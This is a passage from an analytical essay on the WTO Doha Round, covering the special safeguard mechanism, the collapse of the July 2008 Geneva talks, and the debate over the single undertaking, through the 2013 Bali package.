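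Finger (2009), in *A Special Safeguard Mechanism for Agricultural Imports*, used simulations to test how well the trigger formulas identified cases in which a restriction would help the country imposing it. The formulas allowed restrictions more often when the restrictions would do no good than when they would help, and blocked helpful restrictions more often than they allowed them. Finger concluded that it would be better to drop the triggers and let each country exceed its bound rates on a fixed number of tariff lines at any one time. Negotiators would then have had to settle only that number, somewhere between Lamy's 2.5% of lines and the four groups' 7%, and perhaps a limit on the duty.

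Late in the July meeting, Lamy suggested an alternative without numerical triggers. A government could raise its tariff if imports caused "demonstrable harm" to food security, livelihoods and rural development, for as long as necessary, up to a year. Other members could ask a group of experts to review the decision and give a binding ruling within 60 days. This would have avoided penalising normal trade growth, but the South Centre objected that poor countries would again have to prove that imports had caused the harm, which was the main difficulty with the general safeguard. Many lacked the data and staff to prove this.

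## The Geneva meeting of July 2008

Lamy invited ministers to Geneva from 21 July 2008 to settle the modalities for farm and industrial goods, so that members could finish the round by the end of the year. He chose the date with the American election in mind. US negotiators had told other governments that Washington would probably never again be so eager for a deal, according to Blustein's *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations*, which draws on interviews with leading participants and their notes from the main sessions. But the election also made subsidy cuts harder to sell in the United States, and India had to hold its own elections by May 2009.

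### From 35 ministers to seven

The plan was for all members to meet each morning and about 35 ministers to meet in the Green Room each afternoon. Some of the 35 spoke for coalitions. Agence Europe's *Differences over special safeguard mechanism cause Geneva meeting to collapse* (2008) lists Switzerland for the rich food importers, Indonesia for the G33, and Kenya and Egypt for the African countries. Nobody published the full list of ministers or explained the choice.

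For two days the ministers mostly repeated known positions. Kamal Nath, India's commerce minister, was in Delhi, where his government faced a confidence vote, and returned to Geneva on Wednesday 23 July. That day Lamy told members that progress had been "modest", as the Mail & Guardian's *'Modest' progress made in WTO talks* (2008) reported. He also moved the bargaining to a group of seven: the United States, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China. He reasoned that the wider membership would not accept any deal until these seven had agreed on it, and promised to submit any result to all members.

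India asked Lamy to add Indonesia, the G33's coordinator, to the group of seven, but he did not. The group also had no African member. On Thursday morning Switzerland complained first, and African ministers joined in. The South Centre argues that the Green Room now existed mainly to hear reports from the seven. Ministers who had flown in to negotiate sat in their hotels, and some went home. One said on leaving, "I have a government to run back home" (Khor, 2008, *WTO talks near collapse as delegates ponder what comes next*).

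The smaller group did no better at first. On Thursday evening Canada's minister asked each of the seven whether they seriously thought a deal was possible. Lamy put the odds at 50-50. By eight the next morning, he had privately asked each of the seven how far they would move and told his staff that the chance was perhaps 15%.

### Lamy's one-page compromise

Third World Network reported that Lamy had earlier said a text of his own was not the way to bring members together. On Friday 25 July he wrote one anyway, with help from Falconer, Stephenson and Bruce Gosper, the Australian ambassador who chaired the General Council. They tried to guess where a compromise might lie and to spread the difficult concessions among the main participants. At about half past twelve, Lamy handed each of the seven a single page.

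| Subject | Lamy's terms |
|---|---|
| American trade-distorting farm subsidies | limit cut by 70%, to $14.5 billion a year |
| European trade-distorting farm subsidies | limit cut by 80%, to about €22 billion a year |
| Rich countries' highest farm tariffs | cut by 70% |
| Rich countries' sensitive products | 4% of farm tariff lines, plus 2% more in return for extra concessions |
| Developing countries' special products | 12% of farm tariff lines, with an average cut of 11%; 5% of lines could escape cuts entirely |
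| Rich countries' industrial tariffs | Swiss formula with a coefficient of 8 |
| Developing countries' industrial tariffs | Swiss formula with a coefficient of 20, 22 or 25 |

*The page also contained the safeguard terms, with their 140% trigger.*

Rich countries would pay for their sensitive products by letting in more imports at low duties, equal to 4% of domestic consumption.

The terms on special products let developing countries exempt some farm goods from tariff cuts completely, which the United States had opposed. But the required average cut of 11% included the exempt lines, so a country that exempted 5% of its tariff lines would have to cut tariffs on its remaining special products, another 7% of lines, by about 19% on average. India wanted special products to cover 15% of lines, with an average cut of 9%. With 5% of lines still exempt, that would have reduced the average cut on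 the rest to 13.5%. Even 5% of lines could cover a large share of farm imports, because most poor countries import only a few farm goods in large quantities.

For industrial goods, developing countries could choose between a lower coefficient with more exceptions and a higher one with fewer. With a coefficient of 20, a country could either halve the cuts on 14% of its industrial tariff lines or exempt 6.5% of them. With 22, the figures were 10% and 5%, and with 25 there were no exceptions. Limits on the value of imports covered also applied. A 30% tariff would fall to 12% with a coefficient of 20 and to 13.6% with 25, so choosing 20 meant only slightly deeper cuts on most products. If a country halved the cut under the coefficient of 20, the same tariff would fall to 21%.

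A proposed "anti-concentration clause" for industrial goods also caused trouble. It was meant to stop developing countries from using their exceptions to shelter a whole industry. It required the full tariff cut on at least 20% of lines in each chapter of the tariff list, covering at least 9% of imports by value.

The other condition concerned "sectorals", deals in which a critical mass of countries would reduce tariffs in one industry, such as chemicals, to zero or close to it. Lamy's text described these deals as non-mandatory, but added that countries on a list, which was missing, had committed to negotiating at least two of them. Developing countries that joined a deal would get a higher coefficient in the general formula, so staying out of a supposedly voluntary deal would mean deeper cuts elsewhere.

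### Acceptance with conditions

The seven read the page with their advisers for just under an hour and came back with complaints. Peter Mandelson, the EU trade commissioner, thought it did too little to open developing countries' industrial markets. Chen Deming of China and Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, thought the limit on American subsidies was too high. Chen also asked whether China would have to join the sectorals, which he said would break an earlier understanding that they were voluntary. Amorim still said he could accept the package as a whole.

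Nath said, "I reject everything." He put on his jacket to leave. Lamy and the others persuaded him to stay, but he took little further part. He objected mainly to the safeguard, arguing that India's import statistics were so patchy that farmers would be ruined before officials noticed a 40% surge.

Susan Schwab, the US Trade Representative, then had to decide whether to accept the page. Holding back might end the meeting there, with India taking the blame, but accepting would let India keep what the page already gave it and ask for more. She accepted it "as a package" and warned the others against changing it: "Pull one thread and it all unravels." But she also reserved the right to seek more from China, listing what she called potential dealbreakers, among them a demand that China open certain farm and industrial markets.

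The Green Room group saw the page that evening, and the WTO's spokesman told reporters that it had overwhelming support, though not from India. Mandelson spoke more cautiously of "an emerging deal but not a done deal", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Hopes of reaching trade deal revive at WTO* (2008).

The full membership got its first chance to respond on Saturday morning. *Lamy draft faces opposition from many at TNC* (Raja, 2008) reports that several delegations accepted the page or called it a reasonable starting point, but that Argentina, South Africa, Venezuela, Indonesia, India and Bolivia were especially critical. Venezuela rejected the whole text. Argentina objected that the industrial formula would cut its tariffs by a much larger percentage than those of rich countries.

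South Africa's duties on its most sensitive products were already close to the legal limit, so the formula would have lowered the tariffs it actually charged on clothing and cars. Its deputy trade minister said that hundreds of thousands of jobs were at risk and that nobody had consulted South Africa on the numbers.

Lamy answered that the elements were linked and that there was no such thing as partial modalities. Members could not accept the farm terms and leave the industrial ones for later.

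### The American retreat

On the same Saturday morning, American farm and business lobbyists met in the lobby of a Geneva hotel. Their organisations normally supported trade agreements and helped to get them through Congress, but they disliked this one. Bob Stallman, president of the American Farm Bureau, said that Lamy's terms were worse than the drafts from before the meeting, because developing countries could exempt many products and raise some tariffs above their old limits. Frank Vargo of the National Association of Manufacturers estimated that the industrial tariffs actually charged in big markets like Brazil would fall by only about a tenth over about nine years. He wanted sectoral agreements to make up the difference, but saw no point in them unless China took part.

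Congressional staff asked Schwab's team whether it would be better to walk away in Geneva than to bring home a deal that Congress would reject. Schwab asked the staff to be patient while her officials tried to improve the terms.

Over the weekend those officials went to the Chinese mission to ask China to keep cotton, wheat and maize off its list of special products and to join the sectorals in chemicals and machinery. China refused on every point. It had about 10 million cotton farmers, most of them very poor and many in the restive region of Xinjiang. It had also promised its chemical and machinery industries that they would face no further tariff cuts after the steep ones it had made to join the WTO.

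The talks on services went better. At a conference on Saturday, about 30 countries indicated what they might offer, and the United States, the EU and India all came out satisfied. India had wanted the conference held midweek so that it could adjust its position on other subjects in light of the offers, but it took place after Nath had rejected Lamy's page. Nath noted, however, that an American promise of more visas for skilled workers would need Congress's approval.

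### The last three days

On Sunday 27 July the G33 and three other groups, together about a hundred countries, issued their joint statement on special products and the safeguard. Until then, the press had mostly portrayed India as the one country holding up a deal. The statement greatly strengthened Nath's position, though the groups had objected only to particular terms, while he had rejected the whole package.

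The next morning David Shark, a US trade official, told the full membership that the United States had "swallowed hard and accepted" Lamy's compromise. Associated Press' *US slams China, India for putting Doha round into 'gravest jeopardy'* (2008) reported that he accused India of rejecting it and China of backing out of terms it had agreed to. China's ambassador, Sun Zhenyu, replied that his country would cut its applied industrial tariffs by about 30%, while the United States was asking for a subsidy limit well above its current spending. According to Khor and Raja's *US attack on China, India sours the mood at WTO talks* (2008), Indonesia's trade minister, Mari Pangestu, said that the G33 was not blocking the talks but needed more time, and that the package was not take-it-or-leave-it.

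Lamy concentrated on the safeguard because he thought members would settle nothing else until they had settled that. On Monday he tried his alternative, which replaced the numerical triggers with a test of "demonstrable harm". Nath told journalists that he could accept much of it and called on the United States to use it as a basis for negotiation. Schwab refused. Her advisers thought it would be far too easy to abuse, and she told Lamy privately that it was "a mechanism to disrupt trade".

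India was willing to discuss the proposal, but a deal was still not close. Some G33 officials liked that it had no triggers but opposed the test of harm and the binding review by experts. If Schwab had agreed, ministers would have had to negotiate a new safeguard almost from the beginning, on the eighth day of a meeting planned for six.

Late on Monday night, Lamy was in his office with only four of the seven, the American, European, Brazilian and Australian ministers, while Akira Amari, Japan's trade minister, waited outside for several hours. When Lamy came out, Amari banged his briefcase and shouted at him. Lamy never issued the revised draft texts he had planned to release that day.

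On Tuesday 29 July Jean-Luc Demarty, the EU's chief farm negotiator, drafted a last compromise, a two-tier safeguard. Accounts differ on how it failed. *Behind the July failure of the WTO's Doha talks* (Khor, 2008) reports Nath as saying that officials of the seven had agreed on a new draft after three hours' work and that Schwab had then rejected it. In Blustein's account, the Americans, Australians, Indians and Chinese all rejected Demarty's draft. Lamy asked them to try again with different numbers, but Schwab refused and told him it was over. Lamy informed the Green Room that afternoon and the full membership at seven in the evening.

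### Eighteen topics out of 20

Lamy told reporters that members had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and had failed on the 19th, the safeguard (UN News, *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban*, 2008). He estimated that the lost package would have saved importers more than $130 billion a year in tariffs, a figure that is not comparable with economists' estimates of gains in world income. His count of topics seems to have been imprecise. *Failure of talks a serious setback, admits Lamy* (Khor, 2008) quotes him as saying at a press briefing the same evening that ministers had dealt with 23 of 25 items.

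The 20 topics were a to-do list for the July meeting, not the 20 or so subjects of the whole round. Members had left some of those subjects, such as anti-dumping rules and fishing subsidies, until the end. Even if the July meeting had fully succeeded, members would still have had months of work to do on them and on each country's schedule.

Ministers had made real progress on that list. By Monday they had largely settled the remaining questions on export subsidies and broadly agreed on tropical products. In his formal statement of 30 July, *Lamy Statement To Today's TNC*, Lamy (2008) said members had been very close to finalising the modalities.

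Blustein's interviews suggest that the gap was much larger. Argentina, South Africa and Venezuela were still holding out on industrial tariffs. China and the United States disagreed about the sectoral negotiations, which sought deeper tariff cuts in particular industries, and ministers had barely discussed cotton. American lobbies and leading members of Congress opposed the package, so Congress might well have rejected a deal reached in Geneva.

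The chairs of the two main negotiating groups were also more cautious in August. Stephenson reported "substantial convergence, but not consensus" on industrial goods, and noted that many members had accepted the terms only on condition that they got what they wanted in agriculture or elsewhere. Argentina's ambassador said that more countries had objected than Stephenson's report implied. Falconer called the dispute over the safeguard a political divide that no technical solution could bridge. Kanth reported in *Chair punctures WTO chief's assumptions* that Falconer also listed three or four other unresolved farm issues, above all cotton.

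Lamy's count was probably accurate as a tally of topics on which positions had converged, but it is a poor measure of how close members were to a deal, because it weights tropical products and cotton equally and includes topics on which agreement was conditional. A government that had accepted an industrial tariff formula in return for farm concessions could withdraw its acceptance once the farm talks failed. When members met on 30 July, many asked to preserve what they had settled, according to the WTO (2008), but the South Centre noted that they did not agree on what counted as progress.

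### Who walked away

The United States said that India had rejected a fair compromise and China had gone back on its word. Schwab said that five of the seven had still been ready to accept Lamy's page on the last day (Schwab, 2008, *Statement from Ambassador Susan C. Schwab, U.S. Trade Representative*). She also argued that the safeguard others wanted could raise trade barriers above their pre-round levels during a food price crisis. At a press briefing the next day, she denied that the United States had refused to move (Raja, 2008, *Schwab still blaming India and China at press briefing*).

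The charge against India is partly accurate. Nobody present disputes that Nath rejected the page as soon as he saw it. But he did not back out of an agreement, because he had never accepted the terms, and he later agreed to work from Lamy's alternative.

The charge that China backed out of the deal is weak. Chen had objected to compulsory sectorals on Friday, when Lamy presented the page, and nearly all the neutral participants Blustein spoke to disputed the charge. Blustein concludes that the United States could most fairly be accused of abandoning the deal, because it accepted Lamy's page and then insisted on Chinese concessions that were not in it.

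That judgment is a little hard on Schwab, who had said openly on Friday that her acceptance depended on China opening more of its market. China's acceptance depended on the sectorals remaining voluntary, and Lamy's wording allowed each of them to read the page in its own way. The five or six governments Schwab counted in favour had therefore accepted different versions of the deal, and the difference became clear in the weekend talks at the Chinese mission.

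### The suspicion about cotton

Many ministers and diplomats from developing countries believed that the United States had preferred to let the talks fail over the safeguard because cotton came next. The South Centre heard this theory in the corridors as early as 22 July, a week before the collapse. The theory rests on the promise made in Hong Kong to cut cotton subsidies more than farm subsidies in general. Once Schwab accepted a general cut of 70%, she would have had to offer more than 70% on cotton, only two months after Congress had passed a farm law that protected cotton growers. If she refused, the United States would be seen defending a few thousand cotton farms against millions of poor African farmers, whereas it could blame India and China for a breakdown over the safeguard.

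The motive is plausible, and American growers were relieved. On the day of the collapse, the National Cotton Council's *NCC Statement on Collapse of Doha Negotiations* (2008) praised Schwab for "refusing to settle for a bad agreement". But this is not direct evidence of a plan, and several facts count against one. Lamy set the agenda for the seven, and he said he had not put cotton earlier because it depended on other subsidy rules that members still had to settle. The United States had objected to tariffs above the old limits from the second day, and Australia took the same side even though it had no cotton problem to hide.

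The EU offered little on cotton either. In separate talks that Falconer chaired with the African producers, it reportedly refused to cut its cotton support below €272 million a year, a cut no deeper than the 80% it had accepted for farm subsidies in general.

Blustein's account suggests a simpler explanation, which is that American farm and industrial lobbies thought the whole package offered them too little, and the failed talks with China removed the best chance of changing their minds. US officials had hoped that cotton sales to China would soften the growers' opposition to subsidy cuts. Schwab's team therefore had reasons to let the meeting fail whether or not it feared a debate on cotton. The African ministers waited nine days for that debate, which never began. The seven did not reach the dispute over protected food names either.

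### The attempt to reconvene in December

Officials from the seven met again in September and failed to agree on the safeguard. By then the financial crisis had made governments more worried about protectionism. On 15 November the leaders of the G20 (the summit of large economies, not the WTO coalition) promised to agree on the modalities before the end of the year (VoxEU, 2008). Falconer and his counterpart in the industrial talks issued new drafts in early December, and Lamy considered calling ministers back to Geneva for 17 to 19 December.

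The crisis had also made concessions harder. Crop prices were falling, so American farmers had more reason to keep their subsidies. On 2 December the leaders of both parties on the congressional trade committees wrote to President Bush that the deal would provide "little if any new market access for U.S. goods". The main farm and manufacturing lobbies also advised against a meeting, and Indian officials doubted that it could succeed, according to the Environmental News Network's *With No Doha Conclusion in Sight, WTO Considers How to Proceed*.

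On 12 December Lamy told members that he would not call ministers back unless positions changed dramatically over the weekend. Just Food's *No Doha deal in 2008* (2008) reported that he saw an "unacceptably high risk of failure". Positions did not change. On 17 December he said members had moved too little on the safeguard, cotton and the sectorals, according to a US diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *December 17 Meeting of TNC*. He still thought members were not far from agreement on these subjects, but said governments lacked the political drive to finish.

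## Whether the single undertaking caused the collapse

In July 2008 the largest traders failed to agree on farm and industrial goods, and under the single undertaking their failure stopped every other part of the round. Critics blame the rule both for the deadlock and for its spread to the rest of the round. The rule's defenders reply that the same governments would have disagreed under any procedure, and that without a package they would have had less to offer each other.

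### The case against the rule

Before the Geneva meeting, several trade scholars wanted to limit or abolish the rule. Wolfe, who defends it, lists Levy, Howse and Lawrence among the critics but gives most prominence to two economists, Will Martin and Patrick Messerlin. In *Why is it so difficult?* (2007), Martin and Messerlin were not attacking the WTO in general, since they judged that it had coped reasonably well with its growing membership and its "mediaeval" procedures. The Warwick Commission, a panel convened by the University of Warwick, published *The Management of Global Trade* the same year. Evenett reports that Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott of the Peterson Institute later called the rule the round's "fatal flaw".

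The simplest complaint about the single undertaking is that one dispute can hold up everything else. Evenett notes that agreement on 99% of the subjects would not have been enough. The danger was already clear in 2006, when the suspension of the round stopped even the talks on customs procedures.

Critics also say the rule leads to agendas too complex for anyone to understand, and Wolfe concedes part of this. Under the Tokyo Round codes, a country that disliked a set of rules could decline to sign. At Doha nobody could opt out, so governments that would not accept the general terms asked for exceptions and had to negotiate each one in advance. The special safeguard mechanism was one of those exceptions, so the rule helped create the dispute over which the Geneva meeting broke down. But India would have wanted the same protection in any separate farm agreement that bound it.

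The rule did not determine the agenda, however. Ministers left labour rights out to get the round started and later dropped three of the Singapore issues. They had to negotiate on farm trade and services with or without the rule.

A large agenda is hardest on small delegations. Wolfe counts hundreds of formal WTO meetings a year and many hundreds more informal ones, where much of the real work takes place. The guideline that only one negotiating group should meet at a time eased this burden but slowed the talks.

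Some of the damage came from ignoring the rule. All subjects were supposed to move forward together, but in 2005 members informally agreed to hold back services until they had settled the farm and industrial modalities, according to Matthews. Hufbauer and Schott thought the lack of progress on services made rich countries less interested in the round. Service companies would have had little reason to lobby for a deal without knowing what they would get from it.

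### The critical-mass alternative

Martin and Messerlin suggested that members negotiate services by critical mass, in which a group of countries with a large enough share of a given market goes ahead without waiting for the rest. The Warwick Commission recommended using the method more widely.

The Commission had first considered voting. It rejected one vote per member because countries with little trade could outvote those with most of it. It also discussed a double threshold, in which a decision would need the support of a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of world trade or income. It dropped that idea too, because governments would struggle to agree on the thresholds and every vote would override somebody. Instead it proposed that members allow a critical-mass agreement on seven conditions:

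- New rules are needed to protect existing rights, or would bring a clear gain to the world as a whole.
- The rules are binding, and members can enforce them through dispute settlement.
- Only the signatories take on obligations, but they extend the benefits to all members.
- Members consider who would lose from the agreement and how to help them.
- No other international organisation is clearly a better place for it.
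- Members give developing countries that want to take part the technical help they need.
- Any member can join later, on terms no harsher than those the first signatories accepted.

Suppose that 40 countries account for 90% of world trade in medical equipment and agree to abolish their tariffs on it. Exporters elsewhere would also benefit, though their governments had given nothing in return. The 40 could accept this because the outsiders have only a tenth of the trade, but they probably would not if a country with a quarter of the trade stayed out. According to Wolfe, the participants in similar single-industry deals during the Uruguay Round accounted for more than 70% of world trade in the goods concerned.

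The Commission admitted that such agreements would give governments fewer opportunities to trade one issue against another. It mainly wanted to end the requirement that every member accept every obligation. It saw some value in the older idea that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, because this holds packages of trade-offs together. A round that dropped the requirement but kept the older idea could have excused small countries from the farm rules, but all members would still have had to wait until the last disputed subject was settled.

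Critical mass would not have settled the July 2008 dispute, because the governments that disagreed were too large to leave out. American farm groups would not accept lower subsidies without better access to markets like India and China. The chemical and machinery deals were already critical-mass agreements, and American manufacturers saw no point in them without China. The method also suits farm subsidies poorly, because if the United States paid its cotton growers less, the world price would rise for every cotton exporter, whether or not its government had signed the agreement.

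GlobalCapital's *Trade talk blues* says that proposals for smaller deals assume that the WTO's procedures are the main obstacle and that enough governments are eager to negotiate. It treats both assumptions as debatable. The second was plainly doubtful for farm and industrial tariffs in 2008.

### Wolfe's defence of the rule

Wolfe examines the rule by asking ten questions about how the WTO would work without it, including which agreement would come first. Agriculture faces the most resistance, while some rich countries care most about services. Too few members might join either negotiation if they had no hope of a gain in the other. As evidence, Wolfe points out that separate talks on both subjects began in 2000 and "went nowhere".

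This fits the argument that governments will not open their farm markets without getting something else in exchange, but the farm talks ran on their own for less than two years before members folded them into the Doha package in 2001. Governments had also tried to launch a new round in 1999 and could expect another attempt, so they had good reason to save their concessions for it.

Critics of the rule cite the separate deals made in the 1990s on telecommunications, financial services and information technology equipment. Wolfe calls these examples misleading because all three were unfinished business from the Uruguay Round and did not affect the overall balance of members' obligations. By 2008 members had concluded no others like them. He adds that the deals may have harmed the Doha Round, since the industries behind them already had what they wanted and put no pressure on negotiators.

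The Warwick Commission's account suggests that the 1990s deals succeeded because rich countries saw themselves as net exporters in the industries concerned. Being left over from a round cannot be the whole explanation, because the separate talks on shipping after the Uruguay Round failed. The deals show that members can settle a subject separately when the main traders all want an agreement, but they are weak evidence about farm tariffs, where the main traders wanted different things.

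Wolfe's second argument is that the rule gives small members leverage, because others cannot finish without them. The July 2008 talks showed how limited this leverage was. The African cotton producers could have refused the final package, but they could not make the seven large traders discuss cotton. Cotton came last, and the talks collapsed before reaching it.

The third argument is about timing. In a trade round, a country often makes its concessions to one partner and gets its benefits from another. Wolfe borrows a comparison with families who draw names from a hat to decide who buys a present for whom. Suppose Brazil lowers its tariffs on European machinery, the EU buys more Thai rice, and Thailand opens its market to Brazilian soybeans. If the EU ratifies and Brazil does not, European farmers face more competition from Thai rice while European manufacturers still face Brazil's old tariffs.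 Bringing everything into force at once prevents this, although Wolfe found it hard to imagine members doing so with a package as complicated as Doha's.

Wolfe could not determine whether the rule makes rounds longer, because the number of members, the complexity of the subjects and the rule had all changed together. He also looked for another organisation to compare with the WTO. The nearest parallel was the UN conference on the law of the sea, which worked from a single negotiating text, but one case was too few to show whether such rules speed up or slow down agreement.

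Wolfe presented this defence in June 2008, a month before the Geneva meeting. He expected that the single undertaking would have made the outcome possible, however the round ended. After the round stalled, Wolfe (2015) argued in *First Diagnose, Then Treat* that changes in commodity prices and trade flows had fatally undermined it. He still gave little weight to the single undertaking, the size of the agenda or the number of members as causes, but thought the design of the modalities had done some harm.

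### How the rival explanations fare

The single undertaking alone does not explain the Doha Round's collapse, because it also applied to the Uruguay Round, which succeeded after long, bitter negotiations that nearly failed several times. Wilkinson (2017), in *Back to the future*, argues that the Uruguay package was a special case because members were creating a new organisation, and the promise of better rules and dispute settlement made up for some of what developing countries disliked in the trade terms. The Doha Round had neither that inducement nor the threat of exclusion that had helped to close the Uruguay Round. Critics can therefore still argue that an all-or-nothing rule needs an extra inducement or threat to work, which is consistent with the outcomes of both rounds.

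**Small gains.** If Doha failed because exporters had too little to gain, they should have needed the Uruguay Round more. Evenett's figures support this for Europe. EU exports grew by 12% a year from 2001 to 2007 but had fallen by 2% a year during the Uruguay Round. Exporters who can barely keep up with their orders have little reason to fight for a trade deal, which would also explain why lobbies were lukewarm in July 2008. But American exports had not grown faster than during the Uruguay Round, and American lobbies still rejected the deal. They rejected it again in December 2008, after the boom had ended.

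The terms of the negotiation made the gains smaller still. In Evenett's example, a rich country needs a developing country to lower its applied tariffs by 3 percentage points, but the developing country's bound tariffs are 5 points higher than its applied ones, so the rich country must ask for a cut of 8 points. Evenett interprets "less than full reciprocity" to mean that rich countries must cut at least twice as much as developing ones, so the rich country would have to offer a 16-point cut to gain a 3-point one. Many rich countries' industrial tariffs were too low to cut that much. Either condition alone might have left room for a deal, and Evenett doubts that any single factor was responsible.

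His model reduces all trade policy to one tariff for each side, so there are no separate issues for a single undertaking to bundle, yet the talks can still end in deadlock. Bundling was therefore not necessary for the round to fail, but a model without separate issues cannot show whether bundling made failure more likely.

**The rise of China, India and Brazil.** Sauvé considers the shift to a world with several centres of power perhaps the most important cause. On this view, the Uruguay Round succeeded because the United States and the European Community could settle it between themselves, and the July 2008 talks failed because India and China could refuse their terms. This explanation fits both outcomes, but it is less good at predicting which countries would refuse. Brazil was also a rising power, yet it accepted Lamy's one-page proposal, and the United States ended the last attempt at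 a compromise.

China's growth may also have made developing countries less willing to cut industrial tariffs, because a cut for all members would apply to China, whose factories many of them feared. This fits the objections of Argentina and South Africa, which were worried about their clothing industries. In Evenett's model, such divisions among developing countries could not produce a deadlock by themselves, though that result depends on how he assumed each side would react to Chinese competition. When the talks stalled again in April 2011, Lamy blamed differences between the major players over industrial goods. The safeguard was still unresolved, but by then it was clearly not the only obstacle.

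**Opposition at home.** American farm and industry groups disliked Lamy's page, and Congress would probably have rejected it. Messerlin argues in *How Much Further Can the WTO Go?* that large industrial democracies have a lasting problem because governments with thin majorities cannot resist even tiny pressure groups. Erixon (2014) argues in *After the Bali Agreement* that earlier trade deals mostly moved workers between factories, while a bargain of farm goods for services means that a French farmer has to find work in a service industry. He also thinks that fear of further industrial job losses left the United States unable to lead the talks as it had led earlier ones.

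Domestic opposition explains July 2008 well, since it accounts for Schwab's retreat over the weekend and Nath's refusal to give way on farmers. It explains less well why the Uruguay Round succeeded, since that round also asked governments to trade farm reform for gains in services and also faced angry farmers. The two rounds differed in their business support. Business groups in Europe and Japan had campaigned for the Uruguay package, whereas in 2008 the American lobbies that usually favoured trade deals opposed the Doha package.

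Elections are a weaker explanation of the same kind. The Uruguay Round lasted through two American presidential elections, so an approaching vote does not necessarily end trade talks. In 2008, upcoming elections in the United States and India made ministers cautious, but the deadlock continued after both countries had voted.

In an article on the safeguard, Wolfe argues that ministers asked to debate this sensitive subject without preparation were bound to take incompatible positions, from which they might find it hard to retreat. The term had been in the Doha texts since 2004, but ministers had never discussed the safeguard's principles or commercial effects before July 2008, and it was one of the least settled parts of the draft. Wolfe disputes the usual account of a simple clash between India and the United States.

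That convincingly explains why the meeting failed on this subject. But many developing countries had also lacked the expertise to judge the Uruguay Round agreements, and they signed them. Governments can accept rules they do not fully understand if refusing looks worse. The safeguard also remained unsettled at the end of the year, despite more preparation. Wolfe could answer that the damage was already done in July, which may be true but makes his explanation hard to disprove.

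The exclusion of most WTO members from the small-group talks in July 2008 cannot explain why the seven participants disagreed. The seven failed to agree before the other members could reject anything. The excluded ministers had good reason to be angry, and the objections of South Africa, Argentina and Venezuela suggest that an agreement among the seven might have failed later. But exclusion does not always prevent a deal, since the Uruguay Round succeeded even though the major industrial countries decided its last changes while most others looked on.

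### Separating the rule from consensus

Jones (2012), in *Things Fall Apart*, blames the combination of consensus and the single undertaking, which put more strain on the WTO than its chairs and Green Room meetings could handle. Pauwelyn (2026), in *A framework for WTO reform*, criticises both the members' veto and the "straitjacket" of the single package. Because both rules applied throughout the round, their effects are easy to confuse. The table gives a best guess at what would have happened in July 2008 under each combination of the two rules.

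| Rules | Farm and industrial tariffs | Other subjects, such as customs procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus and a single package (the actual rules) | no deal | no deal |
| Consensus and separate agreements | probably no deal | a deal if no member objects |
| Critical mass and a single package | probably no deal | no deal |
| Critical mass and separate agreements | probably no deal | a deal among willing members |

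The tariff column is the same throughout because the United States, India and China disagreed, and no worthwhile agreement was possible without them, whether by vote or in a smaller group. The last column varies with the rules because separate agreements would have let members keep, or at least try to keep, what they had settled on customs procedures. The single undertaking therefore did much more to increase what was lost in the collapse than to cause it.

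The single undertaking was only part of the reason members did not save more of the round, because early agreements also needed consensus. Even if the agreements had been separate, a government could still have blocked one on customs procedures until it got what it wanted on farm trade.

The evidence also cannot show how governments would have behaved if they had never expected a package. Without the rule, some of the members that had conditionally accepted the industrial terms might have settled for less in return, and others might have offered nothing. The failure of the talks does not reveal whether an acceptable deal existed. If it did, governments might have found it with better preparation or by taking the subjects in a different order. Otherwise, at least one large government would have rejected the package whatever the procedure.

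### A change in how members govern trade

Wilkinson thinks that looking for a cause of failure misses part of what happened. He sees each crisis as a fight between governments over how to run the trading system, which the most powerful usually win. He argues that at the WTO's 2015 meeting in Nairobi, rich countries got out of a form of negotiation that no longer worked for them and returned to agreements among smaller groups.

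He calls the result "retro" because GATT members had worked this way for decades. Only 37 of 76 members exchanged concessions in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, and 44 of 84 did in the Tokyo Round. All 123 did in the Uruguay Round. The Commonwealth (2014) had already suggested that the Uruguay Round, with its single package for everyone, might be the anomaly.

With this change, rich countries gave up the larger gains of a deal that covered every member. Developing countries lost a way to make others address their complaints about the Uruguay Round, since few developing countries were likely to join agreements on the subjects that rich countries chose. Wilkinson concludes that they have permanently lost their say in future negotiations.

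That goes too far, because members still need consensus to add a new agreement to the WTO's rulebook, and India has used this requirement to block one on investment. But a government has less to bargain with when it can block only an investment agreement than when its signature is also needed for services, patents and industrial tariffs. Wilkinson's account is also compatible with most of the explanations for the deadlock. Governments can fail to reach a deal for ordinary reasons, such as weak lobbies and an approaching election, and the failure can still shift power towards the governments that need a deal least.

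## What happened once issues were negotiated separately, 2011 to 2026

In December 2011 ministers stopped waiting for the whole Doha package and told negotiators to finish whatever parts they could. The years since are a rough test of whether the single undertaking had been holding the talks back. Members have brought two new agreements into force, on customs procedures and fishing subsidies, and have agreed to end farm export subsidies. They have settled nothing on farm tariffs or the special safeguard mechanism, and individual members have blocked agreements that were not part of any package. The test is imperfect because members started with the subjects they thought easiest, and relations between the United States and China worsened over the same period.

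### The 2011 decision and the Bali package

Ministers left the single undertaking in place. The chairman's closing statement in 2011, which Kanth quotes, committed them to seek "provisional or definitive agreements" before the full package was complete. The clause on early agreements had always allowed partial deals as an exception, but they now became the plan. Each would still need consensus.

The United States and the EU wanted to begin with trade facilitation. Several countries, including some in South America, objected at first. India, South Africa and a few others then asked for something on food stockholding in return.

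Many developing countries' governments buy grain from farmers at a set price, store it, and sell it cheaply to poor households. WTO rules count part of the cost as trade-distorting support, which for most developing countries may not exceed 10% of the value of the crop. The calculation compares the government's price with average world prices from 1986 to 1988. If that average was $200 a tonne and the government now pays farmers $350, the rules count $150 of support on every eligible tonne, even if the world price has risen to $400. India wanted to change this method or exempt the programmes.

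At Bali in December 2013, ministers still adopted a package, though a far smaller one than Doha. It combined the Trade Facilitation Agreement with smaller decisions on farm trade, cotton and the poorest countries. On stockholding, they agreed only to refrain from legal complaints against existing programmes while they looked for a permanent solution, which they hoped to find by 2017.

The Trade Facilitation Agreement also avoided the fight over exceptions that had slowed the Doha talks. Each developing country decides which obligations it can apply at once, which need more time, and which it will apply only after receiving help, so members did not have to negotiate in advance how much leniency Brazil or Malawi deserved. This worked for customs procedures because a country that reforms slowly mostly hurts its own traders. Letting countries choose their own timetable for tariff cuts would be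 much harder.

### India's refusal in 2014

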